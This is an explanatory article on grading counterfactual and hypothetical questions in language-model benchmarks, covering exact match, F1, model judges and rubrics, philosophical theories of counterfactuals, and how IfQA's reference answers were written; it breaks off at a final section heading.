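# Grading Counterfactual and Hypothetical Questions in Language-Model Benchmarks

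## What is a counterfactual question, and how do benchmarks grade answers?

A counterfactual question asks what would be true, or would have been true, if something false were true. For example, which mountain would be the highest if Mount Everest lost 300 metres? Would the First World War have broken out if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived Sarajevo? The supposition in the if-clause is called the premise, and whoever answers has to accept it for the sake of the question. Counterfactual questions are a type of hypothetical question. Hypothetical questions ask what would follow from any supposition, whether it is false, undecided or about the future.

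Researchers ask language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) such questions because a model cannot answer them just by repeating a fact from its training text. They do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some ability. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's final answer matches the reference answer.

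The reference answer is the answer, or list of answers, that a benchmark's makers count as correct. They can work out the answer to a word problem and look up the capital of France in an encyclopedia. But Franz Ferdinand was killed, so they can't look up what would have happened if he had survived.

### Three ways to grade an answer

The oldest and most common method is exact match. A program converts the model's answer and the reference answer to a standard form (lower case, no punctuation, no "a", "an" or "the", single spaces) and checks whether they match. The method goes back at least to *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark, and *BOS Summary* (2026) still uses the same routine. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, all from conference papers up to 2024, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring and 40.7% used it alone.

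Exact match is easy to compute and gives the same result every time, but it ignores meaning. *Quasar* (2017) reports that human testers lost marks for typing "0" where the reference answer was "zero". On *SQuAD*, people's answers matched a reference answer only 77.0% of the time. Most mismatches came from including or leaving out inessential words, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough".

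Benchmark makers therefore often report a second number, token-overlap F1, which gives partial credit. It treats each answer as a bag of words. Precision, P, is the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference answer. Recall, R, is the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced. F1 is 2PR / (P + R). If the model writes "monsoon trough" and the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough", the program drops "the" and finds two shared words. Precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/4, so F1 is 0.67, while exact match gives 0. The human score on *SQuAD* rises to 86.8% under F1.

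F1 treats an answer as a bag of words, so it ignores word order. If the reference answer is "K2", the replies "K2, not Everest" and "Everest, not K2" both get an F1 of 0.5 because they contain the same three words. Both also fail exact match. Srivastava and Memon (2024) complain more generally in *Towards Robust Evaluation*, a survey of question-answering benchmarks, that word-overlap measures miss paraphrase and nuance.

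A model judge, a second language model that grades each reply against the reference answer, avoids most of this. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses one to grade replies to SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. The judge grades a reply that names him and adds the minutes of his goals as correct, although exact match would fail it. It grades a reply that names both Weghorst and Virgil van Dijk as incorrect. Wei's team read 300 graded replies by hand and disagreed with the judge on two.

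That is a very good record, but the questions were written to be easy to grade. For *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of the same benchmark, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had the judge grade each reply ten times, at a setting that makes its output vary, and then read the cases where the grades disagreed most. The judge was inconsistent on approximate numbers (180 stars an hour where the reference answer was 200), hedged replies, and replies that corrected an assumption in the question. For numbers, they added an accepted range to the reference answer, so where it had been 8,282 volunteers, anything from 8,199 to 8,365 now counts. The judge still only checks whether a reply agrees with the reference answer. If that answer is wrong, or is one of several defensible ones, even a judge that compares the two perfectly will misgrade some replies.

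The remaining method is the rubric, a list of criteria that a grader scores one by one. Medical benchmarks often use rubrics because, as *MedRealMM* (2026) notes, several different replies to the same patient may be clinically appropriate. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), each criterion is a yes-or-no question with a weight. A positive weight rewards a fact the reply should contain ("Does the model identify the likely cause as Norovirus?"), and a negative weight penalizes an error, such as suggesting antibiotics for a viral infection. The score is the sum of the weights of all criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights, and limited to the range 0 to 1. Suppose the norovirus criterion is worth 5 points, advice to drink fluids 3, and the antibiotics error −4. A reply that names norovirus, omits the advice about fluids and recommends antibiotics scores (5 − 4) / 8, or 0.125.

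A rubric can be as restrictive as a reference answer. The norovirus criterion requires a specific fact, and a rubric made only of such criteria is a reference answer split into separate items. A rubric differs from a reference answer when its criteria leave the conclusion open and score the reasoning.

### Why fact-lookup benchmarks insist on one answer

Exact match and the judge with a reference answer both work best when a question has one right answer that everyone can check. Fact-lookup benchmarks therefore use questions of this kind. For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues required each question to have a single, indisputable answer, so the writer had to specify the kind of answer expected. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right; the writer has to ask "which city" or "which company". The answer must also not change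 over time, so a question about a character's partner in a television series has to name the season. The writer also had to link to a web page supporting the answer. A second person then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and the question was kept only if the two answers agreed.

Even so, some bad questions got through. A third person answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and 56 of the answers did not match. Fifteen of those mismatches were the judge's mistakes and thirteen were the third person's, which left 28 faulty questions, or about 3%. Some were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without saying whether by road or by air. For others, reputable sources gave contradictory dates, as they do for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Some had two right answers, because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for example,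 was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

Haas and colleagues removed more. At one stage of their clean-up, they dropped 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions, about one in eight, because the question was ambiguous or the sources could not be reconciled. The share of such questions in SimpleQA as a whole is probably lower, since they had been favouring questions that leading models got wrong, and a model can be marked wrong because the reference answer is faulty.

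*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks from Google, has the most explicit version of the rule. Its closed-book questions, which a model answers from memory, must each have an answer supported by Wikipedia. Human checkers mark an answer inaccurate if reliable sources contradict it, if the checkers can find no support for it online, or if the topic is disputed, with evidence on both sides. Inaccurate items are removed unless a simple correction can fix them.

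These rules would exclude the Sarajevo question. Historians disagree about whether a general war was coming anyway, and there is no record of the outcome to settle it. A benchmark maker can still ask two people to answer independently and keep the question if they agree. But their agreement may only mean that they made the same assumptions about a world without the assassination, whereas agreement about Nixon's retirement date usually means that both people found the same fact.

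### Four kinds of question

Not every question with an "if" in it raises this problem, and some questions without one look similar and need the opposite treatment.

*IfQA* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of over 3,800 questions with if-clauses, includes this counterfactual about the past: when would the Tokyo Olympics have started if Covid-19 had not spread around the world? The reference answer is July 24, 2020, the originally scheduled date. The premise is false and will stay false, so nobody will ever observe the outcome.

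A supposition about the future is different, because it may yet come true. The same benchmark has a question about which country the sea is likely to submerge first if its level goes on rising at an accelerating rate. Events could in principle settle that one. If the supposition never comes true, the question turns into a counterfactual and nothing settles it. (Yu and colleagues regard it as a disguised way of asking for the lowest-lying country, which makes it gradable today, at the price of ignoring sea walls.)

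Other questions are set in imaginary worlds defined by rules. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) describes an epidemic in a simulated region of 5,000 people. It gives the model the number of infections up to day 20 and adds that on day 21 a stated share of the population receives a vaccine that cuts the chance of infection per exposure by 95 percent. The model must predict how many people will catch the disease by day 40. The simulator's rules determine the odds of every outcome, so facts about real epidemics cannot change them.

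Unlike the other types, a false-presupposition question takes something false for granted without flagging it, as in "Why is K2 the highest mountain in the world?" The right response is to point out that Everest is the highest. Correcting the premise would be a mistake in the question about an Everest that has lost 300 metres, because the asker knows Everest's real height and wants the answerer to suppose a different one.

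The literature does not always distinguish counterfactual questions from questions that contain false presuppositions. Srivastava and Memon define counterfactual questions as those "with false presuppositions or false misconceptions", and they put *IfQA* in the same category as CREPE and TruthfulQA. CREPE is a set of 8,400 Reddit questions, a quarter of which contain false presuppositions, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. An average score across that category would combine opposite skills, because a model that habitually corrects its user would tend to gain on CREPE and lose on *IfQA*.

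Grammar also doesn't reliably show whether a premise is false. A doctor may say that if the patient had taken arsenic, he would have had exactly the symptoms he does have, because she suspects that he took it. For grading, it matters whether the premise is false, open, or true by the rules of an invented world, and whether the asker wants the answerer to accept it.

### The Everest question, step by step

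The Everest question also comes from Yu and colleagues, who break the answer down into four steps:

1. Look up the height of Everest: 8,848 metres.
2. Apply the premise: 8,848 − 300 = 8,548 metres.
3. Look up the second-highest mountain: K2, at 8,611 metres.
4. Compare the two. K2 is now 63 metres higher, so the answer is K2.

Steps 1 and 3 look up facts found in any encyclopedia, though step 3 also takes a little reasoning, since the answerer has to recognize that the second-highest mountain is the one to look up. Steps 2 and 4 are reasoning, and no document contains their results. A model that only retrieves the fact nearest to the question, the name of the world's highest mountain, will wrongly answer Everest.

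Nobody disputes this reference answer. The benchmark attributes the loss of height to a movement of the earth's crust, and a geologist could ask whether a movement large enough to take 300 metres off Everest would also change K2's height. But ordinary readers change only Everest's height and keep everything else the same, so they all arrive at K2. The precise number also helps to settle the answer, because K2 becomes the highest mountain only if Everest loses more than 237 metres. If the premise had said only that Everest was "somewhat lower", the question would have been underdetermined, meaning that its wording and the background facts leave more than one answer defensible.

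Here the reference answer came from people's judgement, helped by some arithmetic. It can also be calculated from a formal causal model, which is a set of equations stating how each variable depends on its causes, although *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) points out that different equations or causal links would change the result. Lee and colleagues replay their simulated epidemic 1,000 times from the same starting point for each version of the question, with the vaccine and without it, which is impossible in the real world. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) asks questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted, and its rubrics prescribe no particular conclusion.

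| Source of the reference answer | How the makers get it | Example | What a critic can dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's judgement | Annotators reason from the premise and known facts; others check the result | The Everest question from Yu and colleagues | Whether other careful people would hold the same things fixed |
| A formal model | They calculate the answer from equations that state what causes what | A person's income had one of its causes been different | Whether the equations and causal links are the right ones |
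| A run of the alternative | They replay a simulated world with and without the change | The vaccination question from Lee and colleagues | Whether the simulator resembles anything outside it |
| A rubric without a fixed outcome | They list what a good answer must do, whatever it concludes | The smartphone question from Wang and colleagues | Whether the criteria are fair and the grader applies them evenly |

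## Does a question about what would have happened have one right answer?

People who read the Everest question imagine that one mountain is lower and the others are unchanged, though the question doesn't specify this. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about how people choose which facts to keep, and about whether a counterfactual question has exactly one true answer when everyone agrees on the facts.

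### Which facts to keep

Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher, set out the problem in 1947 with an unlit match. The match is dry and well made, there is plenty of oxygen, and nobody strikes it. It seems clear that if somebody had struck it, it would have lit. To derive this, a reasoner starts from the premise that the match was struck, then adds true facts, such as its dryness and the oxygen, and the law that dry, well-made matches light when struck in oxygen. But it is also true that the match did not light. If the reasoner keeps that fact and drops the dryness, the same law implies that if somebody had struck the match, it would not have been dry. Both derivations are valid, and both add only true facts to the premise.

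Goodman proposed keeping only the facts that are "cotenable" with the premise, roughly those that would still have been true if the premise had been. If the match had been struck, it would still have been dry but would not still have been unlit, so the reasoner keeps the first fact and drops the second. But "would still have been true" is itself a counterfactual, so applying the test already requires the kind of knowledge it is meant to supply. Goodman found no way to avoid this circularity.

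Changing only the premise and keeping every other fact doesn't work either. In *Counterfactuals and Comparative Possibility* (1973), David Lewis tries to imagine Caesar not crossing the Rubicon, with nothing else changed. But it is unclear whether Caesar would then have had the same ambitions, or whether his men would still have received orders to cross and got the boats ready. Lewis concludes that "differences never come singly, but in infinite multitudes," so some other facts always have to change too.

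The logician W. V. Quine supplied two examples that philosophers still use. In the first, Caesar is in command in the Korean War. He would have used the atom bomb if we keep his ruthlessness and give him a modern arsenal, but catapults if we keep his knowledge of weapons. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, thinks either answer is right, though not both together, because different conversations call for holding different facts fixed. The second example asks whether, if the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian or Verdi French. Conversational context rarely settles this, since there is no reason to change one man's nationality rather than the other's. A question writer could repair the Caesar question by adding a sentence about what the asker wants to know, but would probably have to change the premise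 of the Bizet question.

In *Some New Thoughts on Conditionals*, Priest calls this the importation problem and compares it to reading fiction. Readers of a story set in Britain around 1900 import many facts about that time and place that the author never mentions. Priest believes that a rule for what readers import into a story would also settle what to import into a premise.

### One closest world, or all of them

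Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, began with how a person decides whether to believe an if-sentence. Add the premise to your beliefs, he suggested, change whatever else you must to avoid contradiction, and see whether you now believe the other half of the sentence. To turn this into a condition for truth, he replaced the stock of beliefs with a possible world, a complete way that things could be. A selection function, f, takes a premise A and a starting world w and picks out one world in which A is true. Then:

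"If A, then B" is true in w exactly when B is true in f(A, w).

If A is true in w, f has to pick w itself. If A is false in w but possible, f picks a world that differs from w as little as possible. If A is impossible, f picks an "absurd world" in which everything is true. Many functions meet these constraints, and Stalnaker thought the speaker's purpose and the audience's beliefs help determine which one applies. He accepted that the logic of conditionals, together with all the other facts, may not determine whether a counterfactual is true. So two people writing a reference answer could agree on all those facts, make no mistakes in logic, and still write different answers.

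Once the conversation has fixed the function, though, there is only one world to look at, and B is either true or false in it. So either "if A, B" or "if A, not B" is true, a principle called conditional excluded middle. Ordinary speech seems to fit it. Stalnaker observes that people deny "If Kennedy were alive, we wouldn't be in this Vietnam mess" by saying that we *would* be. More strangely, the principle also implies that if nobody flips a coin, there is still a fact about whether it would have landed heads or tails, an example Todd, Rabern and Schwarz give in *Illusions of Commutativity*.

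Lewis rejected the principle because of ties. *What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?* sets out the difficulty: there is no good reason to think the world where both men are Italian closer to ours than the world where both are French, or the other way round. Lewis's remedy was to look at every closest world. He then dropped the assumption that there are any closest worlds at all, because of premises such as "if I were over 7 feet tall". For any world in which he is slightly over 7 feet, there is a closer one in which he is over by half as much. In the final version, "if A, would B" is true when there is some degree of similarity to our world within which A is true in at least one world, and B is true in every world where A is. (It is also true, trivially, when A is impossible.)

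Defenders of Stalnaker's view can handle ties by a method called supervaluation. They break the tie in every possible way and call a sentence true if it comes out true each time, false if it comes out false each time, and otherwise neither. Lewis worked the Bizet case through both accounts:

| If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots ... | Lewis | Stalnaker with supervaluation |
|---|---|---|
| both would have been French | False | Neither true nor false |
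| both would have been Italian | False | Neither true nor false |
| both would have been French or both Italian | True | True |
| both would have been neither French nor Italian | False | False |

If a benchmark listed "Italian" as its only reference answer, that answer would therefore be false on Lewis's view and neither true nor false on Stalnaker's. Accepting either "French" or "Italian" would make the grading less arbitrary, but a model that flatly asserted one of them would still get full marks. On both views, the answer that deserves full marks is "French or Italian", which an exact-match program would reject unless the benchmark's makers had listed it.

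Yes-or-no questions have a different problem, which is that "no" can be ambiguous. If the question is whether Bizet would have been Italian, "no" could mean "it isn't true that he would have been" or "he would have been something else". On Lewis's view the first is true and the second is false. On Stalnaker's view the two are equivalent, and neither is true. A program that compares a one-word answer with a one-word key can't distinguish the two meanings.

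The choice between the two theories is still open. Lewis himself conceded, as *Talking about worlds* notes, that it sounds like a contradiction to deny both that Bizet would have been Italian and that he would not have been. That counts in favour of conditional excluded middle, which Todd and colleagues describe as having recently gained in popularity. On Lewis's side is the word "might". He held that "if A, might B" just means that it is false that "if A, would not B". Combine that with conditional excluded middle and trouble follows:

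1. Suppose that if Matt had flipped the coin, it might have landed heads.
2. By Lewis's definition, it is false that it would not have landed heads.
3. By conditional excluded middle, it would have landed heads.

No one accepts that "might" implies "would", so a defender of the principle has to find another meaning for "might".

Both theories agree on two points that matter for grading a chain of reasoning. First, adding a detail to a premise can reverse the answer. A match that would light if struck might not light if it had also soaked in water overnight. Second, counterfactuals can't always be chained together. In Stalnaker's example, if J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI, had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist, and if he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor. It doesn't follow that a Russian-born Hoover would have been a traitor, because the communist Hoover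 is a Soviet citizen in the first conditional and an American official in the second. A long answer about Sarajevo that moves from the archduke's survival to a quiet July, and from there to a peaceful decade, can make the same mistake even if each step is plausible by itself.

### Does changing an event change its causes?

Both theories rely on similarity between worlds, and "similar" is vague. In an example that Lewis borrowed from another philosopher, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, it seems that Jack would not help him. But Jim is too proud to ask after such a quarrel, so if he did ask, the quarrel would not have happened, and Jack, who is generous, would help. The second argument is called backtracking, because it reasons from a change in the present to a change in its causes.

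Lewis allowed that backtracking is sometimes right, when someone in the conversation has invited it, often with the words "would have to have been". Otherwise, he thought, people keep the past as it was. On that reading, the quarrel still happened, Jim somehow overcomes his pride and asks anyway, and Jack refuses. Graders will mostly expect this reading when a question has no conversation around it, but a model that answers "yes, because they can't have quarrelled" hasn't made a logical error.

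Lewis wanted this preference to follow from an account of similarity. He also had an objection to meet. If President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would presumably have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which the wire fails and nothing happens looks far more like ours than a world in ruins, so Lewis's theory seemed to imply that the button would have failed. He answered with a ranking of what matters when we compare worlds:

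1. Most important is to avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Next comes making the stretch of space and time that matches our world *perfectly* as large as possible.
3. After that, avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Approximate similarity in particular facts matters little or not at all.

If the laws are deterministic, two worlds that obey them perfectly are alike at all times or at none. A world in which Nixon presses the button and no law is ever broken therefore differs from ours throughout history, which is very bad on point 2. A closer world matches ours until just before the button is pressed, when a tiny miracle, perhaps a few extra neurons firing, makes Nixon press it. Events then follow the laws, and there is a war. A second tiny miracle could cut the wire and prevent the war, but it wouldn't restore a perfect match, because Nixon's memory, his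 fingerprint on the button and the warmth in the wire would all remain. That world would do worse on point 3 and better only on point 4. Erasing every trace would take a large miracle, which point 1 rules out. So the world with the war is the closest, and its past is the same as ours.

In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, Elga argues that the ranking often fails to favour the past in this way because of irreversible processes such as frying an egg. If we slightly alter a few molecules in the state of the world just after the egg has been fried, then work out what must have come before, we almost always get a bizarre history in which nobody cracked an egg, followed by a future exactly like ours. That world also needs only a small miracle and matches ours perfectly over a vast stretch of time, though in the future. If Elga is right, the ranking doesn't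 explain why we keep the past, and we would need some other reason for doing so.

Even with the past held fixed, Lewis left a gap just before the event. If someone had struck a match that was lying a foot from the box, it could not have crossed that foot in no time, so there must be a short transition, and there may be no fact about how exactly it would have gone. This matters for the Sarajevo question. Franz Ferdinand could have survived because his driver took a different turning, or because he was hit and recovered. Vienna might have responded quite differently to a wounded heir than to one who never met his assassin. (Researchers who use formal causal models avoid the issue by setting the changed variable from outside.)

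### The argument that most counterfactuals are false

Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, reaches a much more sweeping conclusion than Lewis's verdict about ties. A blog post of the same name, *Most Counterfactuals are False* (2007), reduces the main argument to a few lines, which fit a plate that somebody nearly dropped:

1. "If I had dropped the plate, it might not have fallen to the floor" contradicts "if I had dropped the plate, it would have fallen to the floor". (This is Lewis's definition of "might".)
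2. Modern physics gives a dropped plate a minute chance of flying off sideways, so it might not have fallen.
3. Therefore it is false that it would have fallen.

Almost every counterfactual involves some chance of this kind. A vague premise has the same effect. For example, the premise of "If it had rained, the picnic would have been off" includes a light drizzle, and the picnic might have gone ahead in a drizzle.

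The argument applies even to the Everest question. There is some chance, however small, that the movement of the earth's crust that lowered Everest would also have lowered K2 by more than 63 metres. Because of that chance, K2 might not have been the highest mountain, so the reference answer is false, although "K2 would very probably be the highest" could still be true.

Critics usually attack the first step. In a 1986 postscript, Lewis distinguished two meanings of "might". In one, "it might not have fallen" means only that the plate would have had some chance of not falling, which is compatible with its falling. Stefánsson (2017) instead proposes, in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, that there are basic facts about what would have happened, in addition to the physical facts about our world, and offers a new theory of "might" to match. On this view, there is a truth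 about whether the plate would have fallen, although no observation could reveal it. Boylan reports in *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism* that few philosophers accept Hájek's conclusion, but that most of the rest have only defended themselves against the argument and assume that this is enough.

If Stefánsson is right, the Sarajevo question has one right answer, but whoever writes the benchmark's reference answer cannot know what it is. Accepting Hájek's conclusion would not make grading pointless. "The plate would have fallen" and "the plate would have turned into a swan" would both be false, but the first is obviously the better reply because its outcome is overwhelmingly likely. Graders would need to reward high probability instead of truth, and answers to most everyday questions would get the same marks as they do now.

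### Two switches and a light

Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2018), in *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals*, tested how far ordinary people agree about a counterfactual when they know the mechanism. A hallway has a light and two switches, A and B. The light is on when both switches are in the same position and off otherwise. At the moment both are up and the light is on. Participants recruited online read this description, saw a wiring diagram and judged one counterfactual about the circuit as true, false or indeterminate. They also judged the control claim that the light would be off if both switches were down. This claim is false, and the researchers discarded the replies of anyone who didn't judge it false, which left 1,425 of the 2,299 participants.

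The researchers also gave other participants a version with different wiring, in which the light is on only if both switches are up. The last column gives the share of these participants who answered "true".

| Sentence | True | False | Indeterminate | True, with the other wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If A was down, the light would be off | 66.0% | 2.3% | 31.6% | 78.8% |
| If B was down, the light would be off | 65.1% | 3.0% | 31.9% | 88.2% |
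| If A or B was down, the light would be off | 69.3% | 3.9% | 26.8% | 94.5% |
| If A and B were not both up, the light would be off | 22.0% | 36.6% | 41.4% | 85.3% |
| If A and B were not both up, the light would be on | 21.5% | 31.5% | 47.0% | 18.4% |

"A or B is down" and "A and B are not both up" describe the same situations. In a separate test, large majorities called each one true when both switches were down. Yet when the first wording was used in an if-clause, 69% said it was true that the light would be off, compared with only 22% for the second. The drop nearly disappears with the other wiring, so it can't be mainly because the longer sentence is harder to process.

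This is a problem for any theory on which a counterfactual's truth depends only on the closest worlds. In any of the closest worlds where the switches are not both up, at least one switch is down. If A is down, that world is also among the closest worlds where A is down, so by the majority's judgement the light is off there. The same goes for B. On such a theory, anyone who accepts the first two sentences in the table should therefore accept the fourth, however similarity is defined, but most participants didn't. Defenders of similarity theories have since replied that a modified version can account for the results.

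Ciardelli and colleagues replace closeness with a division between background facts, which people hold fixed, and foreground facts, which the supposition calls into question. In their account, when people suppose that A is down, B's position is background, so they keep B up. When they suppose that A and B are not both up, both positions are foreground, so they consider every combination that fits, including both down, when the light is on. The researchers regard this as a default that some people depart from. That may explain why a third of participants answered "indeterminate" to the sentence about switch A, perhaps because they allowed B to move as well. With the other wiring, B's position makes no difference once A is down, and only 11.5% answered "indeterminate", though just 52 people judged that sentence.

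Questions like these would often fail SimpleQA's check that two people independently agree. Two randomly chosen participants from the main experiment would agree about 54% of the time on the sentence about switch A, but only about 35% of the time on whether the light would be off if the switches were not both up. Random guessing among the three options would produce 33% agreement. The most common disagreement on the second sentence is between "false" and "indeterminate", the verdicts that Lewis's and Stalnaker's theories respectively give when the consequent is true in some of the closest worlds and false in others. A benchmark that offered only "on" and "off" would hide this disagreement and leave a model no way to answer that the outcome is open, even when that is correct.

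### Los Angeles on the east coast

Yu and colleagues include the following question in *IfQA*: if Los Angeles were on the east coast of the United States, what would its time difference from Paris be? For most of the year, Paris is nine hours ahead of Los Angeles and six ahead of New York. (For about four weeks it is eight and five, because Europe and America change their clocks on different dates.)

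Someone who answers six assumes that the time zones stay where they are and Los Angeles adopts the time of its new region. Someone who answers nine assumes that the city stays on Pacific time, three hours behind its new neighbours. That would be odd but possible, because governments decide what time a place keeps. Madrid, for example, is further west than London but an hour ahead of it.

Goodman's test doesn't help to choose between them. The fact that Los Angeles keeps Pacific time is cotenable with the premise only if the city would still have kept it on the east coast, which is what we are trying to decide. Stalnaker would say that the asker's purpose determines which possible world to consider, and that purpose is a good reason to answer six. If the city kept its clocks, moving it would make no difference, and it would be strange to ask. Yu and colleagues make the similar but more general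 point that a premise changes events while staying consistent with what readers commonly know about how the world works. Most readers know that a city's time zone depends on its location.

To apply Lewis's ranking, we have to ask how the city came to be there. If it had moved across the continent last night, history would match ours until yesterday and the clocks would still show Pacific time, so the answer would be nine, at least until somebody reset them. But moving a city overnight would take an enormous violation of the laws of nature, which Lewis ranks as the worst kind of difference. A history in which settlers founded the city on the Atlantic coast in the eighteenth century departs less from ours, and that city would almost certainly have joined the Eastern time zone. The background theory supports the same conclusion, because Los Angeles keeps Pacific time as a result of where it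 is, so we can't assume it would still do so if it were somewhere else.

Six is therefore the better answer, though it depends on which facts we choose to hold fixed. If the two readings are equally close to the actual world, then on Lewis's view both "six" and "nine" are false and "six or nine" is true. Hájek would object to "six" in either case, because an eastern Los Angeles might have voted for a different time zone. The question's writer could settle the matter by adding that the city keeps the same time as New York, but answering would then take little more than knowing the time difference between New York and Paris.

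## How do people write reference answers to counterfactual questions?

People who write counterfactual questions usually decide what to hold fixed without saying so. For *IfQA*, Yu and colleagues hired 188 non-specialists through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and let each write at most 30 questions. The average worker wrote about 20.

### How workers wrote and checked IfQA

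Wikipedia has more than six million entries, so a program first picked out suitable passages. It searched for words such as "cause", "due to", "originally" and "initially", and favoured text in the past tense, because pilot tests had shown that workers found it easiest to invent alternatives to the events in such passages. Each worker then received 20 random passages from this selection and wrote questions about at least 10. Workers could also find their own Wikipedia passages, which produced 20.6% of the questions.

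Workers filled in a form with the question, the answer and the sentence from Wikipedia that supported it. According to the instructions, a question "should have a definite answer, not open-ended!" Workers earned 80 cents a question, which the team estimated at $15 to $20 an hour. That rate implies about three minutes per question.

The form also showed five finished examples. At first everyone saw the same five, and workers began to copy them. After reading about a German football club that doubled a donation, for instance, they asked how many cash machines Wells Fargo would have if it doubled the number. Yu and colleagues then switched to random examples from the questions already written. This made the questions more varied, but new workers also learned from earlier ones what sort of answer was acceptable.

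A second worker checked that each question was readable, related to the passage, and understandable without it, and that the given answer was correct. If the checker proposed a different answer, a third worker also answered, and the team decided by vote. This is a weaker test than SimpleQA's because the second worker sees the first answer. Someone who would have answered "nine hours" to the Los Angeles question might well accept "six" on seeing it, because both are defensible, and the question would then never go to a third worker.

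The finished answers average 1.8 words, and 75.1% of them appear word for word in the passage. Yu and colleagues added other ways of writing the same answer, such as "five" for "5", but answers that differ in meaning are much rarer. In the first version of their paper, from May 2023, they report that 11.2% of the questions, or about 425, have more than one valid answer. For the rest, a model has to name the outcome that the workers chose.

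### What the published answers take for granted

Yu and colleagues print about a dozen questions with their answers, and some of these answers are much easier to defend than others.

The question with the safest reference answer is about the 1991 Belgian Grand Prix, where Gerhard Berger started fourth and Nelson Piquet sixth. The worker asked where Piquet would have started if the two had switched starting positions. The reference answer is fourth, which follows from the meaning of "switched". No reference answer would have been safe if the worker had asked where Piquet would have finished.

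Another question needs a slightly more charitable reading. In July 2020, the 7-Eleven chain had shops in 17 countries. If it expanded to five more in 2020, how many would it be in by the end of the year? The reference answer, 17 + 5 = 22, assumes that the chain leaves no country in the meantime and that "five more" means five on top of the 17. If 7-Eleven had entered two new countries that spring, they would already be among the 17, and a reader who counted them towards the five would get 20. Few people would read the question that way, and adding "after July" would rule it out.

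The reference answer for when the Tokyo Olympics would have been held without Covid-19 is the planned date, July 24, 2020. The passage gives the pandemic as the reason for the postponement, so without it there is no known reason to depart from the plan. Something else could have interfered, but that was unlikely, since only the world wars had stopped a Summer Olympics before then. One could still object that the premise only rules out a *rapid* spread of the virus, and a slow spread might also have delayed the Games. A version of the question in the workers' form is less open to this objection because it asks only for the year, and "2020" would still be correct after a two-month delay.

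The answer about the basketball player LeBron James is the hardest to defend. The question is which team he would have played for in the 2018–19 season if he "had not been traded to the Los Angeles Lakers", and the reference answer is the Cleveland Cavaliers. But James was not traded, which would have meant that the Cavaliers sent him to the Lakers. According to the passage printed beside the question, he opted out of his contract with the Cavaliers on June 29, 2018, and became a free agent. His management company announced on July 1 that he would sign with the Lakers.

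Taken literally, then, the premise is true, and the correct answer is the Lakers, his actual team. The worker surely meant "if James had not joined the Lakers", but that wouldn't establish the Cavaliers as the answer either. If everything before July 1 happened as it did, James has no contract and can sign with any team that has room for him. He might well have gone back to Cleveland, but the passage doesn't show that he would have. To be sure of the Cavaliers, a reader also has to assume that he didn't make his June 29 decision, which the question doesn't mention. The reply "He was a free agent, so there's no way to know" gets no credit under exact match, although it fits the passage better than the worker's answer does.

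### The continuation rule

The worker who wrote "Cavaliers" and at least one other who left it unchanged were probably following an unwritten rule, which could be called the continuation rule. Under this rule, without the event in the premise, the earlier state of affairs would have continued or the earlier plan would have gone ahead. James was a Cavalier, so he would have stayed one. The Olympics were due to open on July 24, so they would have opened then.

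The rule also explains the answers to two other published questions. American dog shows judged English and American cocker spaniels together until the American Kennel Club made the English dogs a separate breed in 1946. If the club hadn't done so, which breed would they have been shown with? The reference answer is the American cocker spaniel. The other question is about *Pradhania*, a dinosaur that palaeontologists first regarded as a basal sauropodomorph, an early relative of the giant long-necked dinosaurs. In 2011 a new analysis suggested that it belonged to a narrower group, the massospondylids. Without that result, according to the reference answer, it would have kept its old label. (The worker garbled the premise, which is about whether the analysis showed *Pradhania* to be "a large vertebrate", and the checkers didn't correct it.)

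The continuation rule works when the event in the premise was the only thing that ended the earlier state. The kennel club's decision was such an event, because the club itself decided which breeds to recognize. If it had not separated the two, they would have stayed together, at least until it changed its mind. The rule fails when something else had already ended the earlier state or would soon have ended it. James's contract with Cleveland ended when he opted out, and signing with the Lakers only determined which team he joined next.

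A question writer can check whether the passage says that the event in the premise caused the change. A passage is even better if the people involved considered the alternative themselves, as in one of the examples on the workers' form. The makers of the film *Overboard* moved its release to May 4, 2018, to avoid competing with *Avengers: Infinity War*, which was opening on April 27. The question asks which film would have been *Overboard*'s main competitor if it had come out on April 27. The answer is *Infinity War*, because the filmmakers changed the date to avoid that competition.

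The way Yu and colleagues built *IfQA* probably favours questions that rely on the continuation rule. A program that searches for "originally" and "initially" will find many passages that describe a plan and then an event that changed it. A worker with three minutes and instructions to give a definite answer can put the event in an if-clause and copy the plan as the answer. That would help explain why three-quarters of the answers appear word for word in the passage.

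### Two reference answers to the same question

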